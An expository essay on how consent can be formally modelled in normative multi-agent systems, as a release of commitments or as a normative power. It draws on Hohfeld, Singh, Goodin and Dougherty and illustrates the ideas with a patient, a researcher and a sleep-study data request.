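# Consent as commitment and as normative power in multi-agent systems

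## What does consent change between two agents, and what can defeat it?

In a normative multi-agent system, explicit norms govern how software agents, and often people, treat one another. Each norm is a directed expectation that one party may legitimately hold of another, such as a patient's expectation that a clinic will keep her file confidential. Researchers write norms in a formal language so that a program can work out an action's deontic status, which is whether the action is permitted, prohibited or obligatory for a given agent at a given time.

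The designers deliberately make it possible for members to break the norms. In his course slides *Norms and Organizations*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2025) gives the example of an insurer that wants to approve any spare part above $500 before a mechanic orders it. Singh would rather state this requirement as a norm than have the software block the order until approval arrives, so that in an urgent case the mechanic can order the part without approval and answer for it afterwards.

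Consent is an ordinary way of changing deontic status. Your neighbour may not take your car until you agree that he may. The person who agrees is the consent giver, and the one who may act because of it is the consent receiver. Computing relies on consent constantly, but in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) Singh complained that AI research had no way to represent it or reason about it. He traces the common practice to "notice and choice", a 1960s doctrine of telling people what you will do with their information and then asking them to agree. Websites and software licences adopted it because it is easy to implement. People then accept whatever terms appear, since the terms are complicated and nobody will negotiate them, so the consent that the system records may mean very little.

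### Vera, Ruben and a sleep study

Vera controls access to her medical record. Ruben runs a sleep study, and his research agent, a program that acts on his behalf, asks whether it may read the record for the study. Vera taps "yes" on 1 March, and the agent reads the record on 10 March. Most of the tests below use one of four variants of this story.

- The agent really wants the record for an insurer. Its stated goal, the purpose it declares when it asks, is false.
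- Vera is under sedation after an operation when the request reaches her phone.
- The request comes through the clinic that treats her, and it seems to Vera that her treatment depends on agreeing.
- Nothing was wrong with the yes, but on 20 March Vera changes her mind.

In the first three variants, some fact about how Vera came to agree may prevent her consent from having its normal effect or let someone undo that effect. Such a fact is a defeating condition. The fourth variant has no defeating condition, but it belongs here because systems easily confuse it with the others.

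On 10 March a log of the exchange could look identical in all four cases. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a preprint on collective decisions, shows how little a formal record may hold. Its rule authorises a decision $d$ when the people who consent carry enough of the total stake:

$$\sum_{i} s_i(d)\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Consent}_i(d)] \;\ge\; \theta \sum_{i} s_i(d)$$

Here $s_i(d)$ is person $i$'s stake in the decision, the sums run over everyone it affects, and $\theta$ is a threshold. At $\theta = 1$ everyone with a stake must agree. Consent enters the formula only as a 1 or a 0. The preprint concedes that this digit can encode a verified act of authorisation but cannot distinguish enthusiastic agreement from reluctant acceptance, or from a yes given because every option was unacceptable. If Vera is the only person affected, the inequality depends only on her digit, which is 1 whether she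 was alert or sedated when she agreed.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

To explain what that 1 is supposed to do, most of this literature draws on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who observed early in the twentieth century that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He separated four of them and matched each with the position of the other party. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) applies his scheme to rights over personal information, so it closely fits Vera's record.

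| One party has | The other party has | In the case of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | Vera has a claim that Ruben stay out of her record, and he owes her a duty to stay out |
| Privilege | No-claim | After her yes, Ruben has the privilege of reading, and Vera has no claim that he refrain |
| Power | Liability | Vera can end Ruben's duty by agreeing, and his position is open to change by her |
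| Immunity | Disability | Ruben cannot end his own duty, so Vera's claim is safe from him |

Each row describes one relation from each party's side. "Liability" here means only being subject to someone else's power. It need not be a burden, and Ruben would be glad of his. Singh's slides use "exposure" where the table has "no-claim".

The first two pairs fix what the parties must or may do now, and the last two fix who can change that. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), which develops a logic of agents "seeing to it that" something is so, calls the first two static and the last two dynamic. Consent involves both, because when Vera says yes, she exercises a power that replaces a claim and a duty with a no-claim and a privilege.

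The static part goes easily into symbols. In the language of Markovich and colleagues, $O_{a \to b}\,\varphi$ means that $a$ owes it to $b$ that $\varphi$ holds, and $E_a\,\varphi$ means that $a$ sees to it that $\varphi$ holds. Let $r$ be Ruben, $v$ Vera, and $\rho$ the reading of the record. Before the yes we have

$$O_{r \to v}\,\neg E_r\,\rho$$

so Ruben owes it to Vera not to bring the reading about. After it we have $\neg O_{r \to v}\,\neg E_r\,\rho$, which the language abbreviates as $P_{r \to v}\,E_r\,\rho$. This is a permission in the weak sense, the mere absence of a duty to Vera.

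Vera's claim also holds against people other than Ruben. Hohfeld called such rights "multital", and Markovich and colleagues treat them as a conjunction of duties, one for each other agent: $\bigwedge_{x \neq v} O_{x \to v}\,\neg E_x\,\rho$. A yes to Ruben removes only his conjunct. If the insurer in the first variant reads the record, it breaches a duty that Vera never lifted, whatever one decides about Ruben. The formulas describe the states before and after the yes, but not yet the step between them, which is where a defeating condition has to act.

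Richard Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that valid consent cancels a duty the receiver owed to the giver. The receiver then has a "directed permission", which means that he does not wrong the giver by acting. The act may still be wrong for other reasons. In one of Healey's examples, someone lets you eat her salad after you have promised a third person that you will leave it alone. In another, the owner of a great painting agrees to its destruction, but you may still have a general duty not to destroy great art. Two surgeons may validly agree to have sex with each other when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient, in which case they wrong the patient but not each other.

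Consent can leave other duties in place, even duties owed to the person who gave it. Healey imagines a patient who agrees to either of two procedures. The surgeon still owes the patient a duty of care, so she would wrong the patient, despite the consent, by choosing the procedure she thinks is much worse for them. Similarly, Vera's consent lifts Ruben's duty not to read, but it doesn't affect any separate duty he may owe her to store the data safely, or a promise he made to the hospital. A model that changes the reading from "prohibited" to "permitted" without recording *towards whom* overstates the effect of her consent. Healey avoids the word "privilege" for this reason. Writers use it both for owing no duty to one person and for owing no duty to anybody.

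Keiser (2022) notes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that a promise puts an obligation on the person who makes it, whereas consent gives a permission to the person who receives it. Anyone who wants to represent consent as a kind of undertaking has to account for this difference.

Consent also differs from a lock. Vera's password determines whether the agent can open the file, while her consent determines whether the agent wrongs her by opening it. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, gives the example of a woman who can raise a physical barrier against her husband at will. She has full control over whether he touches her, yet something is badly wrong if she needs the barrier because he does not recognise that her consent matters. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which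 discusses the norm language eFLINT, similarly separates what an actor can physically do from what the norms permit, and separates both from the power to change the norms. An actor may have such a power without permission to use it. Suppose the clinic forbids patients to share records during a billing dispute but leaves the sharing button active and honours any consent it receives. Vera would break a rule by tapping yes, but Ruben would still get his permission.

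### A state of mind, a message, or both

If Vera makes up her mind on Monday and taps yes on Tuesday, philosophers disagree about which of these was the consent. Alexander (2014) holds in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to the act, so Monday's decision was the consent and the tap is only evidence of it. Keiser lists others who identify consent with a different mental state, including Heidi Hurd, for whom it is an intention that the other person act, and Peter Westen, for whom it is acquiescence. On the communicative view, Tuesday's tap was the consent. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes as a strong representative of this view, holds that nothing changes for the receiver until a communicative act has occurred. Hybrid views require both the mental state and the communicative act.

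Singh thinks each of the two simple views leaves something unexplained. If consent is purely mental, it is unclear how a decision that nobody else can observe gives another person a new normative position. If it is purely communicative, mistakes are a problem, because Vera can send a clear "yes" when she meant to press "no".

Defenders of the communicative view can reply that Vera's slip of the thumb was not an act of consent. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), a blog post on the work of the philosopher Schnüriger, reports his suggestion that behaviour which usually signals consent does not always amount to *performing* the act of consent. The blogger guesses that an example would be someone who signs a contract in a language they cannot read. This reply saves the communicative view, but only by making Vera's state of mind relevant again, as part of the definition of the act.

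Keiser draws a different conclusion from the stand-off. She argues that states of mind and outward signs can each create a permission, and that which one matters depends on the context. Suppose Vera privately welcomes the study but has not answered, and the agent reads the record anyway. The agent does nothing she objects to, but it had no good evidence of that, and it is wrong to run a high risk of wronging someone without a strong reason. In the opposite case, Vera answers yes on the screen but privately objects. A hybrid view would treat both cases as the same failure, while Keiser thinks they are different failures.

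For someone building software, views of consent that require an outward act seem to have a clear advantage, because a program receives messages but has no access to the mind behind them. This is presumably part of why *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) bases its formal model on the hybrid view. The paper also takes from that view the rule that consent given by an act can be changed or revoked only by an act, so that both parties know of the change. In its example, a parent lets a child take the car and then falls asleep, and the permission lasts through the night even though the parent is not awake to will it.

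This matters in the fourth variant, where Vera changes her mind on 20 March but tells nobody until the 25th, and the agent reads the record again on the 22nd. The rule of Apeiron and colleagues permits the second reading. For Alexander it looks like a wrong without blame, because he separates the wrong of acting without real consent from the culpability of acting without evidence of it. Healey's 2022 paper offers some support for the public version through a different argument. He holds that part of the value of consent, at least in close relationships, lies in a shared understanding that each treats the other's consent as a constraint, and he suggests that this favours a publicity condition on acts of consent. It is doubtful that this argument extends to a patient and a research agent who will never meet. The case for public withdrawal in software probably rests on the simpler point that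 Ruben's agent needs some way to find out that consent has been withdrawn.

### Nine criteria for valid consent

Consent is valid when it changes the normative relation between the parties. Singh's 2022 paper lists nine criteria for valid consent in a table, grouped by three standards of validity from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. The third column below sorts the criteria by where one would look to check whether they hold, which is more useful for testing models.

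| Criterion | Singh's requirement | Where to look | How it could fail for Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent | The act itself | She agrees only in her thoughts |
| Free will | The giver acts without coercion | The giver's mind, and whoever applies the pressure | She fears losing her treatment |
| Truth | The giver's beliefs are true and complete | The giver's mind, set against the facts | She believes the record is for a sleep study |
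| Capacity | The giver is mentally fit | The giver's mind | She is under sedation |
| Cognition | The giver has the right beliefs and intentions | The giver's mind | She thinks the button closes the window |
| Attention | The giver exercises her mental faculties | The giver's mind | She taps yes while watching television |
| Statutes | The giver meets legal criteria, such as age | The rules of the system | She is fifteen |
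| Power | The receiver does not subjugate the giver | The relation between them | Ruben's clinic decides on her treatment |
| Honesty | The receiver does not mislead the giver | The receiver's conduct | Ruben's agent conceals the insurer |

Four of the nine factors are about the giver's mind, and free will is partly so. Only honesty is wholly about what the receiver does, and only power is about the relationship between giver and receiver. Visibility and statutes fit none of these three categories. They are also the easiest for a program to check, since visibility requires a message and statutes may require a date of birth.

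Several criteria that look alike can fail separately. The insurer variant breaches both truth and honesty, but if Vera misread an honest request, or a friend misinformed her about the study, truth would fail even though Ruben had done nothing wrong. Coercion can come from a relative whom Ruben has never met. The power criterion can be in doubt even without a threat, perhaps simply because Vera knows that the clinic decides on her treatment. A model that examines only the receiver's behaviour would accept the consent in all of these cases except the insurer variant. Singh seems unsure where truth belongs. His paper groups it with the giver's beliefs and intentions, while the slides of his talk treat it as an objective matter, alongside visibility and free will.

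Taken literally, the truth criterion is too strong, because nobody's beliefs about a study, a drug or an operation are complete. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* notes that we ordinarily count people's consent to take an experimental drug as valid, though it would be a mistake to conclude that they need to understand nothing. In medical ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as *sufficiently* capacitated, informed and voluntary. Singh's prose, which is milder than his table, requires that the giver's beliefs include the relevant facts. These weaker standards are more plausible but harder to program, because someone must decide which facts are relevant and how much capacity is sufficient. If Ruben's study has a second sponsor whose name the request omits, reasonable people could disagree about whether Vera lacked a relevant fact.

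The list may also be incomplete. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds that the content of the agreement must be acceptable. In most legal systems, for example, an agreement to become a slave is not binding. His voluntariness condition is also broader, ruling out undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage as well as coercion. Singh can fit some of this under power, and forbidden content under statutes, since he says the norms of the system may prohibit the consent itself. He also asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone desperate, but leaves the question for later research.

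### Void, voidable and withdrawn consent

The nine criteria specify when consent is valid, but not what happens when one is not met. The law distinguishes several outcomes, which differ mostly in timing.

**Void** consent never took effect. If Vera's yes was void, Ruben's duty was in force throughout, and his reading on 10 March was a breach when it happened, even if nobody discovered the defect until the summer. **Voidable** consent is effective until someone entitled to set it aside does so. In that case, Ruben had permission on 10 March, and he keeps it if Vera never objects. If she sets the consent aside on 20 March, any later reading is a breach, but whether the 10 March reading also becomes a breach is a separate question. **Withdrawn** consent was valid but has ended for the future. Vera needs neither a defect nor a reason to withdraw, and the 10 March reading remains permitted.

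The change of mind is a withdrawal, and sedation deep enough to leave Vera unable to understand is the clearest candidate for void consent. The effect of deception and pressure is less settled. Depending on the institution's rules and how serious the defect is, they may make consent void or voidable, or leave it valid with a separate complaint against the receiver.

These outcomes are easy to confuse, because a person who has just discovered the insurer will very likely write "I take it back". If the system records this as a withdrawal, the reading on 10 March stays permitted and Vera loses her complaint about it. This could easily happen under a specification in Singh's course slides, which defines a patient's power of consent over data from health wearables through four events: registering, signing up, allowing a disclosure and revoking. Of the four variants of Vera's story, only the change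 of mind has its own event in the specification.

### Four questions for any model

Each way of modelling consent can face the same four questions.

1. *Can the model state the defeating condition?* It needs some expression for "the real purpose is an insurer's" or "Vera was under sedation". A model that stores only the stated goal has nowhere to put the first of these.
2. *Does the condition change deontic status?* A system may record the sedation faithfully, in a notes field, and go on listing the reading as permitted. The condition has to act on Ruben's duty.
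3. *From what moment?* Here void, voidable and withdrawn consent give different answers about 10 March, and a model with a single operation for ending consent can give only one of them.
4. *Who establishes it?* Vera may not remember the sedation, and a nurse or a chart may have to supply the fact. With the insurer the position is worse, since at the time of the request the party best placed to report the real purpose is Ruben, who has every reason not to.

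## Can consent be modelled as a commitment?

Researchers who write protocols for software agents have studied the social commitment more than any other norm, as Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues observe in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*. It is a public undertaking that one party, the debtor, gives to another, the creditor. The usual notation has four places:

$$C(\mathit{debtor},\ \mathit{creditor},\ \mathit{antecedent},\ \mathit{consequent})$$

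The debtor undertakes that the consequent will come about if the antecedent holds. Suppose Ruben tells Vera that if his agent reads her record, he will send her a summary of the results. With $r$ for Ruben and $v$ for Vera, this commitment is $C(r, v, \mathit{read}, \mathit{summary})$. An unconditional commitment has an antecedent that is always true, written $\top$.

These undertakings are "social" in that they differ from a private resolve. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline cannot intend to board everyone, yet it is committed to every ticket holder. Singh wants outsiders to be able to tell whether a commitment exists, and whether the debtor has kept it, without knowing what either party believes.

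Ruben's commitment is conditional at first, because he owes nothing until the agent reads the record. The reading on 10 March makes the antecedent true and "detaches" the commitment, so Ruben now owes the summary outright. He satisfies the commitment by sending the summary and violates it once it becomes certain that he never will. If the agent never reads the record, the commitment expires and Ruben has done nothing wrong. Deadlines make it easier to tell when a commitment has been violated. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a merchant becomes committed by sending a quote. The customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant is in breach unless the goods ship within five units of the payment.

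A debtor may also cancel a commitment, which Baldoni and colleagues treat as a violation if the commitment is already detached. So Ruben can cancel the summary without breach on 9 March, but not on 11 March.

### Six operations

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), Singh listed six things that agents can do with commitments. His notation then was $C(x, y, G, p)$, which means that $x$ owes it to $y$ that $p$ holds. It has no separate antecedent. $G$ is the "context group", the organisation whose norms apply and which settles disputes between $x$ and $y$. For Vera and Ruben, it could be the hospital.

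| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | What Singh requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor, often by taking on a role | The commitment begins | Appropriate circumstances |
| Discharge | Whoever brings about the promised condition | The commitment is satisfied | The condition really holds |
| Cancel | The debtor | The commitment ends without success | The group's policies allow it |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The debtor is let off, with neither success nor failure | The group's policies allow it |
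| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Someone else becomes the debtor | Both debtors belong to the same group |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Someone else becomes the creditor | Both creditors belong to the same group |

The last column has no specific requirement that the person performing the operation understand it or be free to refuse. Vera could assign her clinic the right to have Ruben stay out of her record, and the clinic could then release him. The assignment would meet the table's requirements even if she made it under sedation.

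Other people's agreement gets little attention either. A creditor has no say in delegation, so Vera may find that a data firm she has never heard of now owes her the summary. In Singh's version, the firm itself at least takes on the debt, unless the group imposes it. Baldoni and colleagues define delegation as the old debtor naming a new one, without mentioning the new debtor's agreement.

Singh does leave room for further requirements. A group can adopt policies that restrict any of the operations, and he makes some commitments impossible to cancel by writing $\mathit{cancel}(x, c) \Rightarrow \mathit{false}$ for a commitment $c$. A hospital could use the same form for release:

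$$\mathit{release}(v, c) \Rightarrow \mathit{alert}(v)$$

Under this policy, a tap by a sedated Vera is not a release, so Ruben's duty continues. Singh's framework permits such a policy. He insists that agents evaluate conditions against the world and not against anyone's opinion, but a condition may refer to a person's mental state. The ontology can therefore state a defeating condition and let it affect deontic status, provided that a designer anticipates it and writes it in. Timing is harder to represent. Singh leaves time out of the 1999 notation for simplicity, and none of his six operations sets aside an earlier release. The policy can therefore make Vera's yes void from the start, but it cannot make it voidable, meaning valid until set aside.

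Someone also has to report the sedation. In *Tosca*, each agent works out the state of a commitment from the messages it has sent and received. A designer could use the language's exception operator to specify that a yes creates a commitment unless there is a report of sedation. But if no nurse or hospital system sends that report, Ruben's agent will infer the same thing from his yes as it would from an alert patient's.

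### Whose agreement does a commitment need?

Commitments already depend on someone's agreement, and the debtor's is the least controversial case. Singh holds that an agent becomes a debtor through its own communications, and objects to models that let one agent commit another. In *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication*, Fornara and Colombetti (2004) model a request as creating a "precommitment", which binds the agent asked only when that agent accepts.

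The commitment model fits well if Ruben asks Vera to upload her record, because her yes makes her a debtor who owes him an upload. But in the story he asks for permission to fetch the record, which the agent can do by itself. Vera's consent leaves him free to act rather than giving her something to do.

Researchers disagree about whether a commitment requires the creditor's agreement. As Singh summarises it, Cristiano Castelfranchi's influential 1995 account of social commitment requires that the creditor have the promised result as a goal, that both parties know this, and that the creditor accept the commitment. One of Castelfranchi's reasons is that otherwise a threat would count as a commitment. If Ruben "commits" to publishing Vera's record, she should be able to prevent the commitment from forming by refusing it.

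Singh replies that refusing does not stop a malicious debtor from doing harm, and that an unwilling creditor can ignore the commitment or release the debtor. He also points to ordinary offers. If he posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship, he is committed once it is in the mail, even though the student may answer weeks later or never. A model that waits for acceptance has no clear description of the time in between, when he is already on the hook if she says yes. Where acceptance does matter, Singh builds it into the antecedent. "If you commit to pay for the goods, I will send them" becomes one commitment nested inside another:

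$$C(a, b, C(b, a, \mathit{goods}, \mathit{pay}), \mathit{goods})$$

Here $a$ is the seller and $b$ the buyer. The seller owes the goods once the buyer has committed to paying on receipt.

Castelfranchi's requirement could leave Vera worse off, although it looks promising for consent because it makes a commitment depend partly on the creditor's mind. Suppose Ruben undertakes to keep her data safe and she "accepts" under sedation. On Singh's account, he is bound by what he said, whatever state she was in. On Castelfranchi's account, if her acceptance is invalid, Ruben has no commitment to her to keep the data safe. A defect in the creditor's agreement therefore deprives her of a benefit that a sedated patient needs more than most.

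A related problem is whether a creditor who doesn't object has implicitly accepted the commitment. Singh thinks that treating silence as acceptance disregards the creditor's autonomy and blurs the difference between a finished commitment and a half-finished one. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues allow that silence can produce a tacit agreement if everyone's silence would obviously be taken to confirm what the others expect, and if the agents share a value of not being hostile. Neither condition is met when a request sits unread on Vera's phone.

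### Consent as release

Ruben owes it to Vera to stay out of her record even before he asks her for anything, so she is already a creditor. When she consents, she releases him from that obligation. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, likewise describes consent as releasing someone from an existing obligation.

Singh's 1999 definitions of Hohfeld's positions make the fit exact. A claim is a commitment seen from the creditor's side, and a privilege is the absence of a claim that one refrain. With $\rho$ again standing for the reading of the record,

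$$\mathrm{Claim}(v, r, \neg\rho) = C(r, v, G, \neg\rho)$$

$$\mathrm{Priv}(r, v, \rho) = \neg\,\mathrm{Claim}(v, r, \neg\rho) = \neg\,C(r, v, G, \neg\rho)$$

Vera's release removes $C(r, v, G, \neg\rho)$, so by the second line Ruben has his privilege. The permission is directed, as Healey requires, because the release removes only what Ruben owed to Vera.

It is hard to explain why Ruben had the commitment in the first place. He never promised Vera to leave her record alone, and Singh traces commitments to something the debtor has said. One answer is that the commitment came with his role. When he registered as a researcher at the hospital, he accepted a commitment to each patient, and Vera can release him from the one he has to her. The other answer is that everyone in the group ought to respect medical records. Singh writes this kind of "ought" as $C(r, G, G, \neg\rho)$, with the group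 as creditor. Vera then cannot release Ruben herself, so the group would have to do it. Singh's ontology can provide for this, because he defines a power as a commitment by the group to perform an operation when the holder requests it. If the hospital has committed to releasing researchers at a patient's request, Vera's yes can serve as that request.

A designer must also decide how broad a commitment Vera is releasing. If it covers every reading for every purpose, consenting to a sleep study lets Ruben read the whole record for any purpose. It is safer to give him separate commitments, such as not to read for research and not to read for insurers, and to have Vera release only the first. If Ruben then reads the record for an insurer, he breaches a commitment that she has not released. This works only if someone can tell the two readings apart, and they look the same in the log.

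### Goodin on the committed giver

When Vera releases Ruben, she ends his commitment. The philosopher Robert Goodin holds that in consenting she also makes one of her own. In *Consent as an act of commitment* (2024), he rejects the mental, communicative and hybrid views of consent. He thinks consent consists of an internal mental act, in which the giver commits herself to herself, and then an external performance, in which she commits herself to the other person. She commits to giving someone permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. The commitment lasts until she undoes it by a similar act.

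Because Goodin emphasises acts, he can easily explain why the sleeping parent's permission lasts through the night. This emphasis also rules out some substitutes for consent. In *Robert Goodin's "Consent Matters"* (2024), a short piece about his book, he rejects David Estlund's idea that it can be enough that a person *ought* to consent. Even if Vera has no good reason to refuse the study, Ruben may not treat her as having agreed.

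In the same piece, Goodin argues that a person who revokes her consent before the other person has acted must at least compensate him for costs he reasonably incurred in preparing to act, and that revoking after he has acted is wrong. Goodin also discusses Jack, whose words lead Jill to believe that he has consented when he has not. If Jack could and should have realised how she would take his words, he must either allow what he seemed to allow or compensate her for reasonably relying on it. If he misled her fraudulently, he forfeits the rights he pretended to waive. If the mistake was innocent or merely careless, he may take back the apparent consent, but he still owes her some compensation. Vera's slip of the thumb, when she meant to press "no", would probably count as a mistake of this last kind.

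These rules protect receivers from givers who mislead them, while in the insurer variant the receiver misleads the giver. The rules also raise a problem for the idea that consent consists in commitment. Jack ends up with much the same duties as someone who consented, although Goodin says that he did not consent. So the fact that a person is bound in this way doesn't settle whether she agreed to anything.

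A. John Simmons anticipated part of Goodin's view. The web page *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes him as writing in 1976 that promises, contracts and consent are all meant to change people's rights and "to generate obligations on the 'consenters'". But Simmons also drew a contrast like Keiser's between promising and consenting. According to a companion page, *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, he held that the primary purpose of consent is to authorise what someone else does, which would make any commitment by the giver secondary.

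An earlier article, *Permissive consent*, raises a separate objection to the internal act. It holds that nobody can consent in the mind alone, and that outward behaviour does not report an act already completed there. Goodin agrees that the inner act is not enough. The dispute is over whether Vera, who decides on Monday and taps on Tuesday, did the first half of consenting on Monday or only made up her mind to consent.

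### Not objecting and permitting

If Vera's consent commits her to something, the obvious candidate is not objecting when Ruben reads. Singh's 1999 paper comes close to this, saying that speakers who grant permission commit themselves either to allowing the act or to releasing the hearer from an earlier commitment. Neither commitment amounts to a permission. A commitment to release Ruben does not itself release him, just as a promise to repay a loan does not repay it.

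The commitment to allow the reading might look like this:

$$C(v, r, \mathit{read}, \neg\mathit{object})$$

Vera is the debtor here, whereas Ruben is the debtor in his duty to stay out, $C(r, v, \top, \neg\mathit{read})$. Both commitments can hold at once. If Ruben reads, he breaches his, and if Vera then complains, she breaches hers. Similarly, a shopkeeper who promises a teenager's parents not to report a theft restricts what she does about it, but the theft still wronged her.

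A permission also doesn't require the commitment. Vera can let Ruben read her file while telling him that the study is a waste of money and that she will say so to anyone who asks. She can also let him read whatever he finds there without promising to keep anything in it. Her permission removes his duty to her to stay out of the file. Some consent also comes with a promise not to interfere, as when a landlord lets a tenant in for a fixed term, but a designer should record that promise separately.

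Goodin could answer that the content of his commitment is permission itself, not silence. That avoids the counterexamples, but then the permission, rather than the commitment, removes Ruben's duty. A formal model still needs an operation that removes this duty, and $C(v, r, \ldots)$ does not contain one, whatever the designer writes as its last argument.

### Free withdrawal

Vera may change her mind on 20 March for no particular reason. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why people can withdraw consent at will but can't withdraw promises in the same way. In his example, Alfred makes an appointment for a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend must not do the piercing, even knowing that Alfred will later say it would have been fine. If Alfred had promised to help the friend move house, he could not have freed himself by saying he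 took the promise back.

Commitments in Singh's sense are looser than promises, and in this respect are closer to consent. The debtor can cancel at will, and the context group decides on any penalty. A merchant who cancels an order because a tsunami destroyed the factory may owe no penalty, while one who cancels to get a higher price may lose the right to trade in that marketplace. A hospital could choose not to penalise a patient who withdraws consent.

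Whether Vera breaches her commitment not to object by withdrawing consent depends on how the designer writes its antecedent. If the commitment is unconditional, it is detached from the start, and by the rule of Baldoni and colleagues any cancellation violates it. If its antecedent is *read*, she can cancel without breach only until the agent reads. This is close to Goodin's view that revoking consent after the act is wrong. But the reading on 10 March detaches Vera's only commitment, so she violates it by cancelling on 20 March, even though she has no complaint about that reading and only wants to prevent more. To avoid this, she needs a separate commitment for each reading, much as *Tosca* ties each merchant's commitment to a particular order number.

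Goodin's compensation could be a further commitment whose antecedent is the cancellation. If Ruben had paid a technician to prepare for Vera's data and she cancelled, she would owe him the reasonable part of that fee. This seems fair between two businesses, but it is strange to charge a patient for leaving a study.

So commitments can express withdrawal, but they do not explain why it should be free. Dougherty rejects the explanation that consent carries a tacit condition, "unless I change my mind", because the friend would have to stop even if Alfred had called his consent unconditional. A commitment with that condition would also be empty, since someone who undertakes not to object unless she objects has undertaken nothing. Dougherty finds a simple appeal to autonomy no better, because following Alfred's earlier decision would also let Alfred decide.

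Dougherty's own explanation is that a rule putting present dissent above past consent keeps people's options open and reduces mistakes about whether they consent. It seems right to treat this rule as a policy of the group in Singh's framework, where it would apply to Vera whatever she had committed herself to.

The rule has exceptions. Dougherty sets aside binding contracts, such as leases that cannot be cancelled, and withdrawals by people who are not competent to make them. If a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic begs the surgeon to stop, the surgeon is plausibly permitted to carry on. Opinions differ about milder cases. Andy Egan imagined sirens whose song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants, so he asks his sailors to untie him. Dougherty thinks they must untie him, but a conference audience of philosophers voted 27 to 10 that they may keep him tied.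 A system that tests Vera's competence to consent therefore also needs to test her competence to withdraw consent, and Singh's definition of *cancel* includes neither test.

If Vera's consent was a release, withdrawal is harder to express. The release ended Ruben's duty, and Vera cannot restore it alone, because only a debtor can create a commitment by its own word. The hospital could commit itself to restoring the duty at her request, or Ruben could agree in advance to stop when told:

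$$C(r, v, \mathit{withdraw}, \neg\mathit{read\_later})$$

Vera's message then detaches this commitment. If she sends it on 25 March and it arrives a day later, then for a day she will expect Ruben to stop although he does not yet know that he must. King and colleagues call this misalignment, and their method generates extra messages so that the debtor eventually learns what the creditor already expects. These messages close the gap, but Vera's freedom to withdraw now depends on a commitment by Ruben, which he can also cancel unless the hospital's policies forbid it.

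### What Ruben undertakes

Ruben's undertaking to stop is one of several a consent receiver might give. The most useful one concerns purpose. The 2025 model by Apeiron and colleagues also has the receiver make a commitment. This differs greatly from Goodin's idea because it binds the party who gains the permission. Vera's consent on 1 March might then involve all of the following.

| Commitment | Debtor | What happens to it |
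|---|---|---|
| $C(r, v, \top, \neg\mathit{read})$ | Ruben | Vera releases him from it on 1 March |
| $C(v, r, \mathit{read}, \neg\mathit{object})$ | Vera | She makes it by consenting, if Goodin is right that consent binds the giver |
| $C(r, v, \mathit{read}, \mathit{study\_only})$ | Ruben | He makes it by stating his purpose |
| $C(r, v, \mathit{withdraw}, \neg\mathit{read\_later})$ | Ruben | He makes it when he asks, or takes it on with his role |

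Ruben gains a permission only in the first row. In the third, Vera gains a claim against him that she did not have before she consented.

Another type of commitment covers what Ruben says about the present. Singh calls a commitment "dialectical" when the debtor asserts that something is true, and "practical" when the debtor undertakes to bring something about. Ruben makes the dialectical commitment $C^d(r, v, \top, \mathit{purpose\_is\_study})$ when he tells Vera that he wants the record for a sleep study. In the insurer variant, the claim is false when he makes it, so he is in breach on 1 March, nine days before the agent reads anything. He breaches the practical commitment in the third row when he uses the data for the insurer. Establishing either breach doesn't require knowing Vera's mental state.

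However, both are breaches of what Ruben undertook, and Vera's release in the first row still stands. Unless a policy makes the release depend on the truth of his statement, under the model he lied about a reading he was permitted to do. In the sedation variant, Ruben really is running a sleep study and uses the data for nothing else, so he keeps every commitment in the table and the model shows no breach.

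## Can consent be modelled as the exercise of a power?

In the commitment model, Vera can release Ruben from his duty to stay out of her record, but she needs the hospital or Ruben to restore that duty. A different approach lets her make both changes herself. It treats her consent as the exercise of a normative power, which is the ability to change norms by an act done for that purpose.

The purpose requirement excludes many acts that change norms. If Ruben steals the record, he may owe Vera compensation, but he has not exercised a power, because he did not steal it in order to owe her compensation. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), which uses human institutions as a guide to designing AI systems, traces this idea to Hohfeld. He tied power to "volitional control", meaning that the holder deliberately alters legal relations by performing certain acts. By that standard, Vera does not exercise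 her power when her thumb slips and hits yes, although a program that receives only the tap cannot distinguish this from a deliberate yes.

### Power without permission, permission without power

Canon law provides a clear case of a power that its holder is forbidden to use. A man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers, but the church no longer allows him to exercise them. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, use this example to show that a forbidden act can still have its normative effect. Their opposite case is smoking, which is permitted in some places but requires no institutional power and is not a way of changing anyone's rights or duties.

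Vera would be in the former priest's position if she tapped yes during a billing dispute, against the clinic's rule. Her sister would be in the smoker's position if Ruben asked her whether he could read Vera's record and she said "of course". The sister would have broken no rule, but Ruben would still owe Vera exactly what he owed her before.

Software tends to hide the difference between permission and power. Sileno and colleagues mention the command that grants privileges in the MySQL database and the "allow" setting on Apache web servers. Such systems grant permission to do something together with the power to do it, so no one has one without the other.

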